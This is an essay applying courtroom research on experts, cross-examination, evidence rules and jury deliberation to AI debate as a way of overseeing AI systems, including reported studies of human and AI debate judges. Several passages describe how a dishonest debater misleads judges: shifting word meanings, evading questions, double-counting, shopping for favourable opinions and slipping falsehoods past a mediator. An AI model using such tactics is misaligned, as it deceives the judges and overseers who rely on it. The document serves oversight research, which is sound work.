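Jurors who suspect experts of being hired guns have some reason to. Kovera calls the problem adversarial allegiance, the tendency of experts to evaluate evidence in favour of the party that hired them. Murrie and colleagues (2013) tested this by paying more than a hundred forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, telling some that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the difference could not be explained by lawyers choosing sympathetic experts.

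Courts can appoint a neutral expert so that the expert doesn't favour either side, but jurors may then listen less carefully. Brekke and colleagues (1991) compared an expert who testified for the prosecution under questioning by lawyers with a court-appointed expert under questioning by a judge. Jurors remembered more of the partisan expert's testimony and found that trial more interesting. The experiment changed both the expert's role and the questioner, so either or both could explain the results. Austin and Kovera also tested a court-appointed expert and found no effect on verdicts or on jurors' ability to recognise flawed science. However, only 71% of their participants had noticed who hired the expert, which would have made any effect harder to detect.

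Some Australian and Canadian courts let each side keep its own expert but require the two experts to write a joint report before the trial, without their lawyers, on where they agree and disagree. The experts then testify together about the remaining disagreements and question each other. This method, called concurrent testimony, could help by narrowing the dispute, as a good debate should. Kovera's laboratory collected data from three studies of whether it reduces experts' allegiance to the side that hired them and improves jurors' decisions, but she described the studies before the results were available.

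A third method is to have an intermediary choose a qualified expert, who reviews the case without knowing which side requested the review. To find out how jurors respond, Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged medical malpractice trial with two experts, one of whom was blinded in some versions (*The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, 2012).

The blinded expert was more credible and roughly doubled the odds of a favourable verdict for the side that called them. Without a blinded expert, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. Doubling the odds of that finding would raise the figure to about 63%, and halving them would lower it to about 30%. A blinded expert also moved damages by more than $100,000 in favour of the side that called them.

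Robertson and Yokum wrote the case so that the doctor was negligent. The blinded expert therefore moved verdicts towards the right answer when testifying for the patient and away from it when testifying for the doctor. Jurors trusted the blinding procedure, which is sensible only if blinded experts are more often right.

A side could defeat the purpose of blinding experts by asking several and calling only the one it likes. Suppose that each blinded expert has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others. A side with a false case then has a 20% chance of getting a favourable opinion if it asks one expert, but a 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, chance of getting at least one if it asks three. To prevent this, courts would need to tell jurors about every opinion a side had requested.

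Researchers could build a similar procedure into AI debate by putting a disputed point to another model in neutral words, without revealing which debater asked. This should keep the model from favoring either debater, but not from making errors that all the models share. A debater could easily repeat the question until it got a favorable answer, so the judge would have to see every answer.

### Questioning an earlier copy of a debater

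In AI debate, cross-examination can also mean questioning a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate, which no court can do. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, credits the idea to Barnes and Christiano (2020), who had found that debaters could win by using ambiguous language.

Human debaters at OpenAI argued about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The target was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Unstructured debates didn't work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject.

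Barnes and Christiano therefore made each round focus on one disputed claim from the previous round. The dishonest debater then began to change the meaning of words. In a debate about a floating iceberg, "the iceberg" could mean either the ice and the air inside it or only the ice, depending on which helped the dishonest debater at the time. An honest debater could explain the switch, but this was hard to do in the few words the judge had time to read.

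For example, there are four primes up to 10: 2, 3, 5 and 7. Alice claims there are five, arguing that there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges the first count, Alice lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Both lists are correct if "between" includes the endpoints, but Alice has counted 5 twice.

Under the 2020 proposal, Bob can question a copy of Alice from the moment she made the two claims. The copy doesn't know which claim he will challenge. Bob asks whether each range includes 5:

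- If the copy includes 5 only in the first range, the second contains one prime, so Alice's count of two is wrong.
- If the copy includes 5 only in the second range, the first contains two primes, so her count of three is wrong.
- If the copy includes 5 in both ranges, Bob accepts both counts and challenges the addition.
- If separate copies give conflicting answers, Bob shows the conflict to the judge.

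In a case this simple, Bob could ask Alice to define her terms before choosing what to challenge. The copies become useful when a full definition would be too long for the judge to read. They work as if Alice had written out her whole argument in detail at the start and Bob could look up any part of it. He questions the copies outside the main debate and shows the judge only the answers he needs.

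In theory, with an idealised judge, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. The judge still reads only a small part of such a solution, because the copies' answers commit the debater to the rest.

This kind of questioning avoids some problems of courtroom cross-examination. A copy that hasn't seen the later debate can't adjust its answer to suit the current argument, and the judge only has to notice that two answers conflict. This is more like asking an expert whether a study had a control group than whether it used a good measure.

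But honest debaters can be inconsistent too. Bob might ask such an obscure question that two honest copies of Alice interpret it differently, then present the difference as a lie. The judge would have to decide whether the inconsistency matters to the argument. Mock jurors have shown some ability to do this. In a study by Berman, Narby and Cutler (1995), an eyewitness who was inconsistent about the culprit lost more credibility than one who was inconsistent about the scene. Researchers could also require Bob to question many copies, so that one odd answer would not be enough to discredit Alice.

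An evasive debater might never say anything specific enough to contradict. Barnes and Christiano hoped that such a debater would also be unable to build an argument, since an opponent could quote each refusal to commit. They also worried that training might be unstable, because a dishonest debater would benefit from being unpredictable to its opponent while coordinating with copies of itself. Cross-examination also doesn't help an opponent who can't tell which part of a long argument is wrong.

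Human debaters can't fully reproduce the method, because someone who has heard the challenge can't forget it before explaining what they originally meant. Barnes and Christiano suggested two substitutes. Debaters could go back to an earlier round when an answer surprised their opponent, commit to a meaning and replay the debate from there. Alternatively, each debater could have a partner who left the room before the debate began and later tried to answer from the debater's notes. The first depends on good faith, and they had not tested the second.

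UK AISI lists replicating the benefit of cross-examination in human experiments as open work, and notes that later human debates, such as those run by Michael and colleagues, did not use it. Now that language models can debate, researchers could also test cross-examination with AI debaters and human judges. Researchers can restart a model from any saved point in a transcript, which provides the earlier copy that a human debater can't. Half of the debates could allow both the honest and dishonest sides to cross-examine.

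## Excluding evidence and instructing the judge

Cross-examination and opposing experts respond to misleading testimony after jurors have heard it. The trial judge can also exclude the testimony before jurors hear it, or instruct jurors on how to treat it. In AI debate, exclusion would mean deleting an argument before the debate judge reads it, and instruction would mean warning the debate judge about it.

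### How leaving out relevant evidence can help

*Rule 403*, mentioned earlier, is the most general ground for excluding evidence in American federal courts. Judges applying it weigh the value of relevant evidence against dangers such as misleading the jury, unfair prejudice and confusion.

It may seem odd that jurors could do better with less information. Suppose the other evidence leaves a 50% chance that a defendant committed a burglary, and jurors could also hear about an old burglary conviction. If that conviction should multiply the odds of guilt by 1.5, the correct probability is 60%. Jurors who react as though it multiplied the odds by 4 will arrive at 80%, which is 20 percentage points too high. Without the conviction they stay at 50%, only 10 points too low, so excluding it brings them closer to the right figure. But if they overreact only a little and multiply the odds by 2, they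 arrive at 67%, and the court should let them hear it. (All these numbers are invented.)

A trial judge therefore has to estimate both what the evidence is worth and how far jurors will overvalue it, which is evidently hard. A separate rule covers past convictions that a lawyer uses to attack the honesty of a defendant who testifies. If the crime did not involve dishonesty, the judge may admit the conviction only if its value as evidence outweighs its prejudicial effect. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts have misapplied this test and admitted convictions that were inflammatory or resembled the crime charged. Those are probably the convictions most likely to mislead a jury. Higher courts seldom correct the mistake, because defendants can appeal such a ruling only if they testify. The committee voted 7 to 2 in May 2026 to recommend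 a stricter test.

### Whether trial judges can recognise unsound science

The *Daubert* decision requires trial judges to check the science behind expert evidence themselves. They should consider whether the theory is falsifiable, meaning some observation could prove it wrong, and how often the method gives wrong answers. They should also ask whether other scientists have reviewed the research and whether the field generally accepts it.

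Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 American state judges about this role in *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). The judges overwhelmingly supported it, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability and only 4% error rates. Few judges have a scientific background. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, cites a finding that about 7% of federal judges majored in science or technology.

Some experts also misunderstand error rates. *Up to the Courts*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, quotes a judge who asked an expert for the error rate of his method. The expert answered that it was zero, because juries had convicted the defendant in every case where he had testified.

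Kovera and McAuliff tested judges' decisions in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000). The judges read about the same sexual harassment expert as the lawyers described earlier, who had failed to criticise the expert's research properly. Only 17% would have admitted the testimony, and neither the quality of the study nor its publication in a peer-reviewed journal affected their decisions. The judges were sceptical but not sensitive to quality, so they would have excluded most of the sound research along with most of the flawed research.

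Judges with scientific training rated the sound study higher, and the study with a confound lower, than untrained judges did. But they were no better at noticing a missing control group or possible experimenter bias.

Trial judges also tend to leave the screening of expert evidence to jurors and lawyers. Furman's committee had the rule on experts rewritten in 2023, partly because many courts were leaving jurors to weigh requirements that the trial judge should have enforced. Judges also usually screen evidence only when a lawyer objects. *The Verdict Is In* (Association for Psychological Science, 2020) reports that lawyers challenged psychological assessments in about 5% of the cases reviewed, and a third of those challenges succeeded. Courts therefore excluded the evidence in fewer than 2% of cases, although only 40% of the psychological tests had generally favourable reviews from specialists.

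More training might make judges more willing to exclude evidence. In a survey by CSAFE (2025), judges who reported more training in forensic science also reported excluding more forensic evidence. That could be an improvement, but they may be excluding more evidence of every kind.

Poor screening can be worse than none if jurors assume it works. *The Gatekeeper Effect* (2009) reports two mock-trial studies in which participants found expert evidence more persuasive when it was presented in a trial than when the same evidence was presented outside a courtroom. Telling them that the judge had evaluated the evidence made no further difference, which suggests they had already assumed so. If all judges were like those Kovera and McAuliff studied, an expert with a flawed study would be as likely to reach the jury as one with a sound study, and jurors would have no reason for this extra trust.

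In *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*, Faigman (2025) wants courts to send expert reports to independent scientists for review. When the *Daubert* case returned to a lower court, the judges there called themselves "certainly no match" for the witnesses they had to assess. Faigman co-founded a company that provided such reviews. In one Mississippi case, it gave the trial court two independent reviews of each side's reports on auditing standards, and two more on causation and damages. The company closed in 2020. Many lawyers had wanted reviews that supported their own case, and some judges were reluctant to hire a business. If courts try this again, they should probably commission the reviews themselves rather than leave that to the parties.

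### Telling jurors to disregard what they have heard

Jurors sometimes hear evidence they should not have heard, for instance when a witness mentions it by accident. The trial judge could declare a mistrial and start again with a new jury, but a retrial is expensive, so judges usually tell the jurors to disregard the evidence instead.

Researchers have doubted since the 1950s that telling jurors to ignore evidence works. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes an early experiment at the University of Chicago in which mock jurors learned that a defendant had insurance. Jurors told by the judge to ignore the insurance awarded more money than those who heard about it without any objection. The instruction may have drawn their attention to it.

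*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not remove the effect. A lawyer's objection made evidence more influential if the judge then allowed it. Jurors seemed more likely to disregard evidence when the judge gave a reason for excluding it.

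The reason given for excluding evidence affects whether jurors disregard it. In an experiment that Sandberg and colleagues describe, mock jurors convicted less often when told that an inadmissible wiretap recording was unreliable than when told that the police had obtained it illegally. An illegal recording can still be accurate, so jurors who want the right verdict have some reason to use it. This suggests that jurors sometimes fail to disregard evidence because they don't want to, rather than because they can't. In AI debate, the reason for ignoring an argument would normally be that it is misleading, which a judge should find easier to accept than illegality.

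Sandberg and colleagues then tried to improve the instruction with four additions. Their mock jurors read about a killing in a bar fight and learned of the defendant's old conviction. In the full version, the defence lawyer questioned why the prosecution had mentioned the conviction, the judge explained that old convictions are less relevant, and the jurors promised in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence and advised future jurors on how to do so. In the first experiment, the estimated chance of a not-guilty vote was 60% with all four additions and 48% with none.

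The second experiment, with 624 people, was less convincing. Conviction rates did not clearly differ between the four groups, and the additions worked better than a plain instruction only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction and is easier to pass. Hearing about the old conviction had not clearly raised the conviction rate either, so there was little bias for the additions to remove. The group that received them had the lowest conviction rate, below that of people who never heard about the old conviction. One explanation is that the defence lawyer also suggested that the prosecution's case was weak, which gives jurors another reason to acquit but doesn't help them disregard the old conviction.

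### Whether professional judges do better

Many courts assume that professional judges can ignore evidence that jurors cannot. These courts often relax the rules of evidence when a judge decides the case alone. In such trials, the judge usually has to see disputed evidence to rule on it.

In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested this assumption by giving judges information they were legally required to disregard. The judges had difficulty ignoring a settlement demand, a confidential conversation between a lawyer and client, the sexual history of an alleged rape victim, and a plaintiff's criminal record. This information influenced their decisions even when they had just ruled it inadmissible.

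There were exceptions. The judges managed to ignore information that police had obtained by violating a defendant's right to counsel. They also ignored what a search had found when deciding whether the police had good enough grounds for it. Judges often rule on searches, so practice may help, but the pattern doesn't prove that. Legal training does not give judges a general ability to put information out of their minds.

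### Warnings about eyewitnesses

Jurors who are warned about eyewitness testimony are still supposed to use it, but to give it the right weight. English courts combine warnings with exclusion. Since the 1970s, judges have had to stop cases that rest on very weak identification evidence, and to warn jurors to be careful in other cases that depend substantially on an identification.

Both parts depend on the trial judge. The judge in Sam Hallam's murder trial let the case go to the jury, and Hallam was convicted in 2005, largely because of eyewitnesses. But when the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2012, it said the identification evidence "was never very satisfactory".

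New Jersey gives jurors a much fuller instruction on the weaknesses of eyewitness memory. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) tested it on mock jurors who heard either strong or weak identification evidence. The instruction made jurors doubt the strong identification about as much as the weak one, so they became more sceptical but no better at telling strong evidence from weak. As explained earlier, added scepticism does little to help a debate judge who has to pick a winner.

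A later experiment in *Evaluating witness testimony* (Helm, 2021) is more encouraging. Helm thinks ordinary warnings fail because they state conclusions without explaining them. Telling jurors that a confident witness may be wrong does not help them decide whether *this* witness is wrong. Jurors also build a story as they listen, so a warning after the testimony may come too late.

Helm's 411 British participants read a simplified account of the Hallam case. In the strong version, two witnesses independently named the defendant straight after the killing. In the weak version, one named him only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other only after hearing his name from the first. All eight memory experts who read the weak version said they would acquit.

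Before reading about the case, some participants received a basic warning from a judge. Others received a longer "training direction", which described research on false memories and explained how they form. A third group received neither. Afterwards, participants said whether they agreed with three statements about memory that experts generally accept.

| Statement | Agreement with no direction | Agreement after training direction |
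|---|---|---|
| Testimony often reflects things a witness learned after the event | 67.8% | 78.0% (borderline) |
| Witnesses sometimes pick someone they saw in another context | 48.6% | 70.9% |
| Things unrelated to accuracy can affect confidence | 74.0% | 86.5% |

The basic warning made no clear difference to any of these answers. Helm concludes that the training direction also did more to help participants apply their knowledge to the case. People who agreed with the statements were less likely to convict, but that link alone could reflect general doubt about witnesses. The whole study took participants only about 15 minutes, so it is unclear how well the benefit would last through a long trial.

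The equivalent for a debate judge would be a short lesson before the debate, with worked examples of a misleading argument and a sound one that resembles it. Without the sound example, the judge might learn only to distrust a particular style.

### Notes, tutorials and checklists

Jurors who understand the evidence may need fewer warnings. Hans recommends letting jurors take notes and question witnesses, and showing them statistics visually. She and her colleagues tested several such aids in a mock trial about DNA from hairs found in a suspect's sweatshirt. Jurors watched a one-hour video in which two experts disagreed.

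Notebooks with the experts' slides and a glossary helped jurors, as did a checklist that guided them through the decision. Taking notes and asking questions made no difference, though they often do in other studies. An hour of testimony may have been short enough to remember without notes. A debate judge already has a written transcript, so a glossary or checklist is probably more useful than a memory aid.

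Tutorials can also teach jurors about a subject before the experts start arguing. In a small study, a video about the patent system greatly increased viewers' knowledge, but some patent lawyers objected that the video was biased towards the patent office. AI debate would have the same problem if a model wrote the tutorial, because the model's mistakes could influence the judge before the debate began. Knowledge does not always remove bias, however. Hans cites research in which people with more scientific literacy were more biased when they assessed evidence about climate change.

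Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich recommended checklists for professional judges in *Blinking on the Bench* (2007). They had found that judges rely on many of the same intuitive shortcuts as other people. A checklist makes a judge consider each relevant point instead of stopping at a first impression.

A checklist might have a debate judge identify the claim that decides the dispute and check whether the opponent answered it. It should not simply have the judge favour a certain kind of evidence, such as the physical clues in Liu and colleagues' detective stories, because dishonest debaters would learn to supply it.

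### Evidence rules for AI debate

The suggestion that AI debate could borrow rules of evidence comes from the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe. He thinks these rules may show which kinds of argument cause trouble, because courts have long experience with high-stakes arguments in front of fallible people. Developers could train debaters to avoid those arguments, or a mediator could remove them before the debate judge sees the transcript.

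Courts restrict the use of character evidence to prove what a person did, and they limit second-hand reports of what somebody said. A debate protocol might similarly stop debaters from attacking each other's honesty in general terms, or from describing a document without quoting it.

Exclusion should be easier in AI debate than in court. A witness may blurt something out in front of the jury, but a mediator can edit a debate transcript before anyone reads it. If a banned argument gets through, researchers can delete it and show the rest to a fresh copy of the AI judge. This is equivalent to a mistrial but takes almost no effort. Researchers therefore don't have to ask an AI judge to disregard what it has read, and they can replace a human judge who has read a banned argument.

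Choosing the mediator is harder. A mediator no more capable than the debate judge will probably be fooled by the same misleading arguments, just as trial judges miss flaws that jurors also miss. A mediator as capable as the debaters might recognise more of them. But if people could trust that model to say which arguments are misleading, they could probably ask it for the answer and skip the debate. If it held a mistaken belief, it might, without the judge knowing, remove the arguments that would have exposed the mistake.

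A weak mediator can still enforce rules that do not require it to know who is right. Software can check that a quotation matches its source or that a statement stays within a word limit. A simple model could probably check that an accusation of error identifies a particular sentence. O'Keefe notes that some evidence rules are specific while others, such as Rule 403, are broad standards. Weak mediators should probably enforce only the specific rules, because applying Rule 403 requires judging how much an argument is worth. But a debater can obey every specific rule and still mislead the judge, for instance by quoting selectively.

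Broader screening would catch more misleading arguments but also remove more true ones. If the mediator wrongly deletes 5% of true statements and its errors are independent, a true argument with five essential steps has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of losing at least one. A dishonest debater may need only one persuasive falsehood. If the mediator catches 70% of falsehoods and the debater tries three, the chance that at least one gets through is about 66% (1 − 0.7³). Returning rejected statements for rewriting instead of deleting them would save some true arguments, but it would also give a dishonest debater another attempt.

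Some bans would remove useful information even if the mediator applied them perfectly. For example, a complete ban on discussing past errors would protect debaters who are often confidently wrong. It would be better to let researchers supply each debater's record of past errors.

The mediator should also work out of the judge's sight. Steblay and colleagues' results suggest that a judge who sees an objection fail may give the disputed argument more weight. Jurors trust evidence that a trial judge has admitted, so debate judges who know about the mediator may also believe whatever it leaves in. Researchers could measure this effect by telling only some judges about the screening.

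Training debaters to avoid certain arguments removes the need for a mediator in every debate, but somebody still has to recognise violations during training so they can be penalised. The random expert audits discussed earlier could do this. A less obvious drawback is that training leaves no record when a debater learns to avoid a true argument because it resembles a banned one. A mediator's deletions do leave a record, so researchers can check how many true arguments it removed.

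### Rules that serve other purposes

One reader of O'Keefe's proposal questioned whether evidence rules developed to find the truth. The rules may serve other purposes of the legal system, and the people who wrote them may have been wrong about which evidence misleads.

O'Keefe replied that finding the truth is the rules' stated aim and explains most of them, but acknowledged exceptions. For example, a lawyer's conversations with a client stay confidential to protect their relationship, even if revealing them would help the jury. Wistrich and colleagues also distinguish rules that exclude evidence to improve accuracy, such as Rule 403, from rules that exclude it for policy reasons. Researchers could therefore borrow only the first kind.

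That answers the objection's point about purpose, but not its point about mistakes. Courts learn little from long experience about whether a rule improves accuracy, because they seldom find out which verdicts were wrong. Appeals provide only limited feedback. Wistrich and colleagues cite a count of thirty verdicts that American appeals courts reversed for evidentiary errors in 1990, when federal trial courts held about 20,000 trials a year. Even those reversals established only that a trial judge had broken a rule, and the verdicts may still have been factually correct.

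AI debate researchers can test a rule on questions with known answers, which courts cannot do. They could show some judges the full debate, others a version without the banned arguments, and a third group a version with the same amount of text removed at random, because a shorter debate may be easier to judge whatever the mediator removes. Researchers should report judges' accuracy separately for debates where the mediator cut the true side's argument and debates where it cut the false side's. They should then repeat the test with debaters who know the rule and have had a chance to find ways around it.

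## Several judges, deliberation and the burden of proof

Evidence rules and instructions are meant to help a single judge, but courts seldom leave a serious criminal verdict to one layperson. A jury usually has six or twelve members, who discuss the case, vote, and convict only if they are very sure. AI debate researchers could copy this by giving several judges the same transcript.

### When a majority beats a single judge

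In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more accurate as a group grows, as long as each member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. If each of three judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers the cases where all three are right, and the second covers those where exactly two are. When members are wrong more than half the time, a larger group does worse.

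| Each judge is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of seven is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 71% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% |

If a skilled wrong argument lowers each judge's accuracy from 60% to 40%, adding judges therefore makes the wrong verdict more likely.

An average can hide this problem. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of questions, but only 20% of the time on the rest, where the false answer is easy to argue. Overall, one judge is right 60% of the time and a majority of seven is right 71% of the time. But on the misleading questions, the majority is right only 3% of the time, compared with 20% for one judge. Adding more judges can't raise the panel's overall accuracy above 80%.

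Adding judges also doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes, since seven judges who always agree are no more accurate than one. In *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment*, Bottom, Ladha and Miller (2002) point out that modern versions of Condorcet's theorem assume that each member weighs the evidence perfectly. Real people weigh it imperfectly and often err in the same direction.

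### What deliberation does to a jury

Jurors deliberate as well as vote. They can correct each other's misunderstandings, so one juror who has noticed a flaw in an argument may persuade the rest. Kalven and Zeisel doubted that this happens often, because the side with the most votes at the start usually won.

In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans found the same pattern in questionnaires from 3,497 jurors in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Juries convicted 89% of the time when a large majority favoured conviction on the first vote, and acquitted 87% of the time when a large majority favoured acquittal.

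Sixty-two percent of the jurors said they had changed their minds at least once during the case, and 24% said they had done so during deliberation. But some gave in without being convinced. In 38% of the juries, at least one member would have reached a different verdict alone.

These figures don't show whether deliberation improves verdicts. A large majority may win because it has the better evidence, and jurors' first votes did follow the strength of the evidence. But if a skilled wrong argument has already persuaded most jurors, deliberation seems unlikely to prevent a wrong verdict.

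Experiments conflict on whether deliberation reduces bias. Kaplan and Miller (1978) found that it could remove the influence of irrelevant information. MacCoun (1990), in *Emergence of Extralegal Bias During Jury Deliberation*, found that a defendant's looks influenced mock jurors only after they had deliberated, when those with an attractive defendant moved towards acquittal.

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in judgement*, conclude that neither groups nor individuals are always more biased. The answer depends mainly on how a group turns its members' opinions into a decision, but also on its size and on how its members leaned to begin with. A majority vote of seven illustrates this. Suppose that some irrelevant fact makes each juror 10 percentage points likelier to convict:

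| | Juror without the bias | Juror with the bias | Majority of seven without the bias | Majority of seven with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close case | 50% | 60% | 50% | 71% |
| Weak case | 10% | 20% | 0.3% | 3% |

The vote doubles the effect of the bias in the close case and removes most of it in the weak case. *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (1999) uses this kind of analysis to explain why Kaplan and Miller's result should hold only in relatively extreme cases. This is a problem for AI debate, because people would most want a panel for questions that divide individual judges.

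Deliberation can also favour one verdict over the other. MacCoun and Kerr (1988), in *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation*, combined earlier experiments and found that jurors who favour acquittal have more influence than an equally large group who favour conviction. They then formed groups of four that began with two jurors on each side. The groups leaned towards acquittal when told to convict only if guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, but leaned neither way when told to decide which side was more likely to be right. Jurors who privately wrote down arguments for both verdicts instead of deliberating did not become more lenient. Deliberation seems to favour acquittal because, under the stricter standard, a juror who favours it only has to raise a doubt.

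For a time, it was unclear whether this happens in real juries. Waters and Hans saw no such pull towards acquittal in their data. But Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, reanalysed three studies of real juries after correcting what they considered a bias in how the researchers had coded the votes. They found a pull towards acquittal that was weaker than in mock juries, and suggest this is because the evidence in real trials is usually more one-sided.

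Jury size matters less for the verdict than one might expect from Condorcet's theorem. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size* (Saks and Marti, 1997) combined 17 studies of six- and twelve-member juries. The larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups, deliberated longer and failed to reach a verdict more often. They may also have remembered the testimony better, but these findings don't show that they were right more often.

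A larger group is still more likely to include somebody who notices a well-hidden error. If one person in ten would notice it, a group of six includes at least one such person 47% of the time, and a group of twelve 72% of the time. In a simple vote, that person would be outvoted, but deliberation is useful if they can convince the others.

### People who judged debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested both voting and deliberation in AI debate. They wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supercomputers. Each question had a true and a false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words. People recruited online made 507 judgements.

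The false statements followed from a mistaken general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably believe that US policy in the 1970s only supported research into them. In fact, the government banned civil supersonic flights over land, which kept Concorde off routes across the country. Roughly half of the participants began with the right general belief about their topic and half with the wrong one. All of them chose a statement before reading the arguments and again afterward.

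| Procedure | Right at the start | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then another question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
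| Debate, vote of three weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

After correction for the number of tests, only the plain debate and the two voting procedures show a statistically significant improvement.

In the plain debate, 21% of people moved from the wrong statement to the right one and 4% moved the other way. In consultancy, the two shares were similar, at 20% and 23%. Debate helped most among people who had started with the wrong general belief, raising their accuracy from 20% to 44%. But most of that group still chose the false statement, even though an equally capable debater had argued against it.

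The comparison with consultancy is less certain than the improvement within the debate group. After the arguments, the two groups were only 9 points apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance with groups of 92 and 80 people. The debate group had also started 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve.

Most of voting's improvement came from the debate, although voting looks like the best procedure in the table. The researchers put people who had separately read the same debate into 72 groups of three, without bringing them together, and counted each group's votes before and after the debate. Across the three conditions that supplied the voters, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach the right majority verdict 63% of the time, almost exactly what the groups achieved. Voting therefore seems to have added about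 four percentage points to a single judge's accuracy.

Weighting each judge's vote by confidence raised accuracy from 62.5% to 65.3%. That is a difference of two groups out of 72, which is too few to conclude that weighting works better than counting votes equally.

Deliberation did not improve accuracy. Small groups discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. About 5% of participants switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and about as many switched the other way, but participants' average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. The discussions may have been too short to settle a scientific question, although Carro and colleagues cite earlier research in which brief discussions improved group estimates.

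In the other deliberation condition, two AI models joined one person, and each model argued for a different statement. The participants weren't told whether they were talking to people or machines. Their accuracy rose by three points during the discussion, an increase that could be due to chance.

After debate, more confident judges were more often right, but only up to a point. In the plain debate and human deliberation conditions combined, 61% of people were right after the debate, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75. Raising the cut-off to 85 improved this only to 75% and left out almost three-quarters of the judgements. After consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 although accuracy did not improve.

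### AI judges, alone and in panels

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges. When these models judged without any assigned belief, they could already answer many of the questions correctly, and debate clearly helped only GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

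The researchers then instructed judges to hold either the true or the false general belief about a topic, so that the debates would have more errors to correct. Debate clearly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 7 and 10 points. With Claude Sonnet 4, it moved each group further towards the belief it had been given, and accuracy rose from 91% to 93% for judges given the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% for those given the false one. Consultancy moved both groups towards the middle, from 92% to 75% and from 11% to 21%, as one would expect if the judge tended to defer to whoever was speaking.

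The small models were also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. When Gemma had no assigned belief, it chose the true statement 68% of the time if the argument for it came first and 27% of the time if it came second.

The researchers gave most judges on a panel the true belief in half of the cases and the false belief in the other half, so most panels started near 50%. Some panels consisted only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Others mixed models from different companies, each with an invented personal background.

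| Panel | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Seven copies, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | – |
| Three copies, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Seven copies, weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | – |
| Three copies, free discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven copies, free discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
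| Three copies, forced consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three mixed models, free discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven mixed models, free discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Forcing a panel of copies to agree made it less accurate. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time under forced consensus, compared with 25% in free discussion. Accuracy fell mostly in panels whose majority held the true belief, from 93% to 82%. Part of this drop may be an artefact of scoring, because Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong if it never agreed. About 16 of 386 panels never did, and they could make up as many as 16 of the 24 panels that went from right to wrong.

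In free discussion among seven copies of one model, minority judges switched sides 17% of the time if they had been given the true belief and 9% if they had been given the false one. In mixed panels of seven, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11% and 28%. A correct minority therefore had a better chance of persuading others when the judges were different models.

Deliberation raised the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven by 6 points, but about half of this gain recovered what they had lost during the debate. The reason for the gain is uncertain. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the mixed panels differed from the others in both their models and their invented backgrounds. The mixed panels also included judges that had outperformed Claude Sonnet 4 when judging alone. Members of these panels were the least likely to follow a false belief they had been given, which may have made them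 easier to correct.

The AI judges' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 was about 10 points more confident when its answer fitted its assigned belief, but only 3.5 points more confident when its answer was correct. Giving more weight to confident AI judges may therefore amplify their prejudices.

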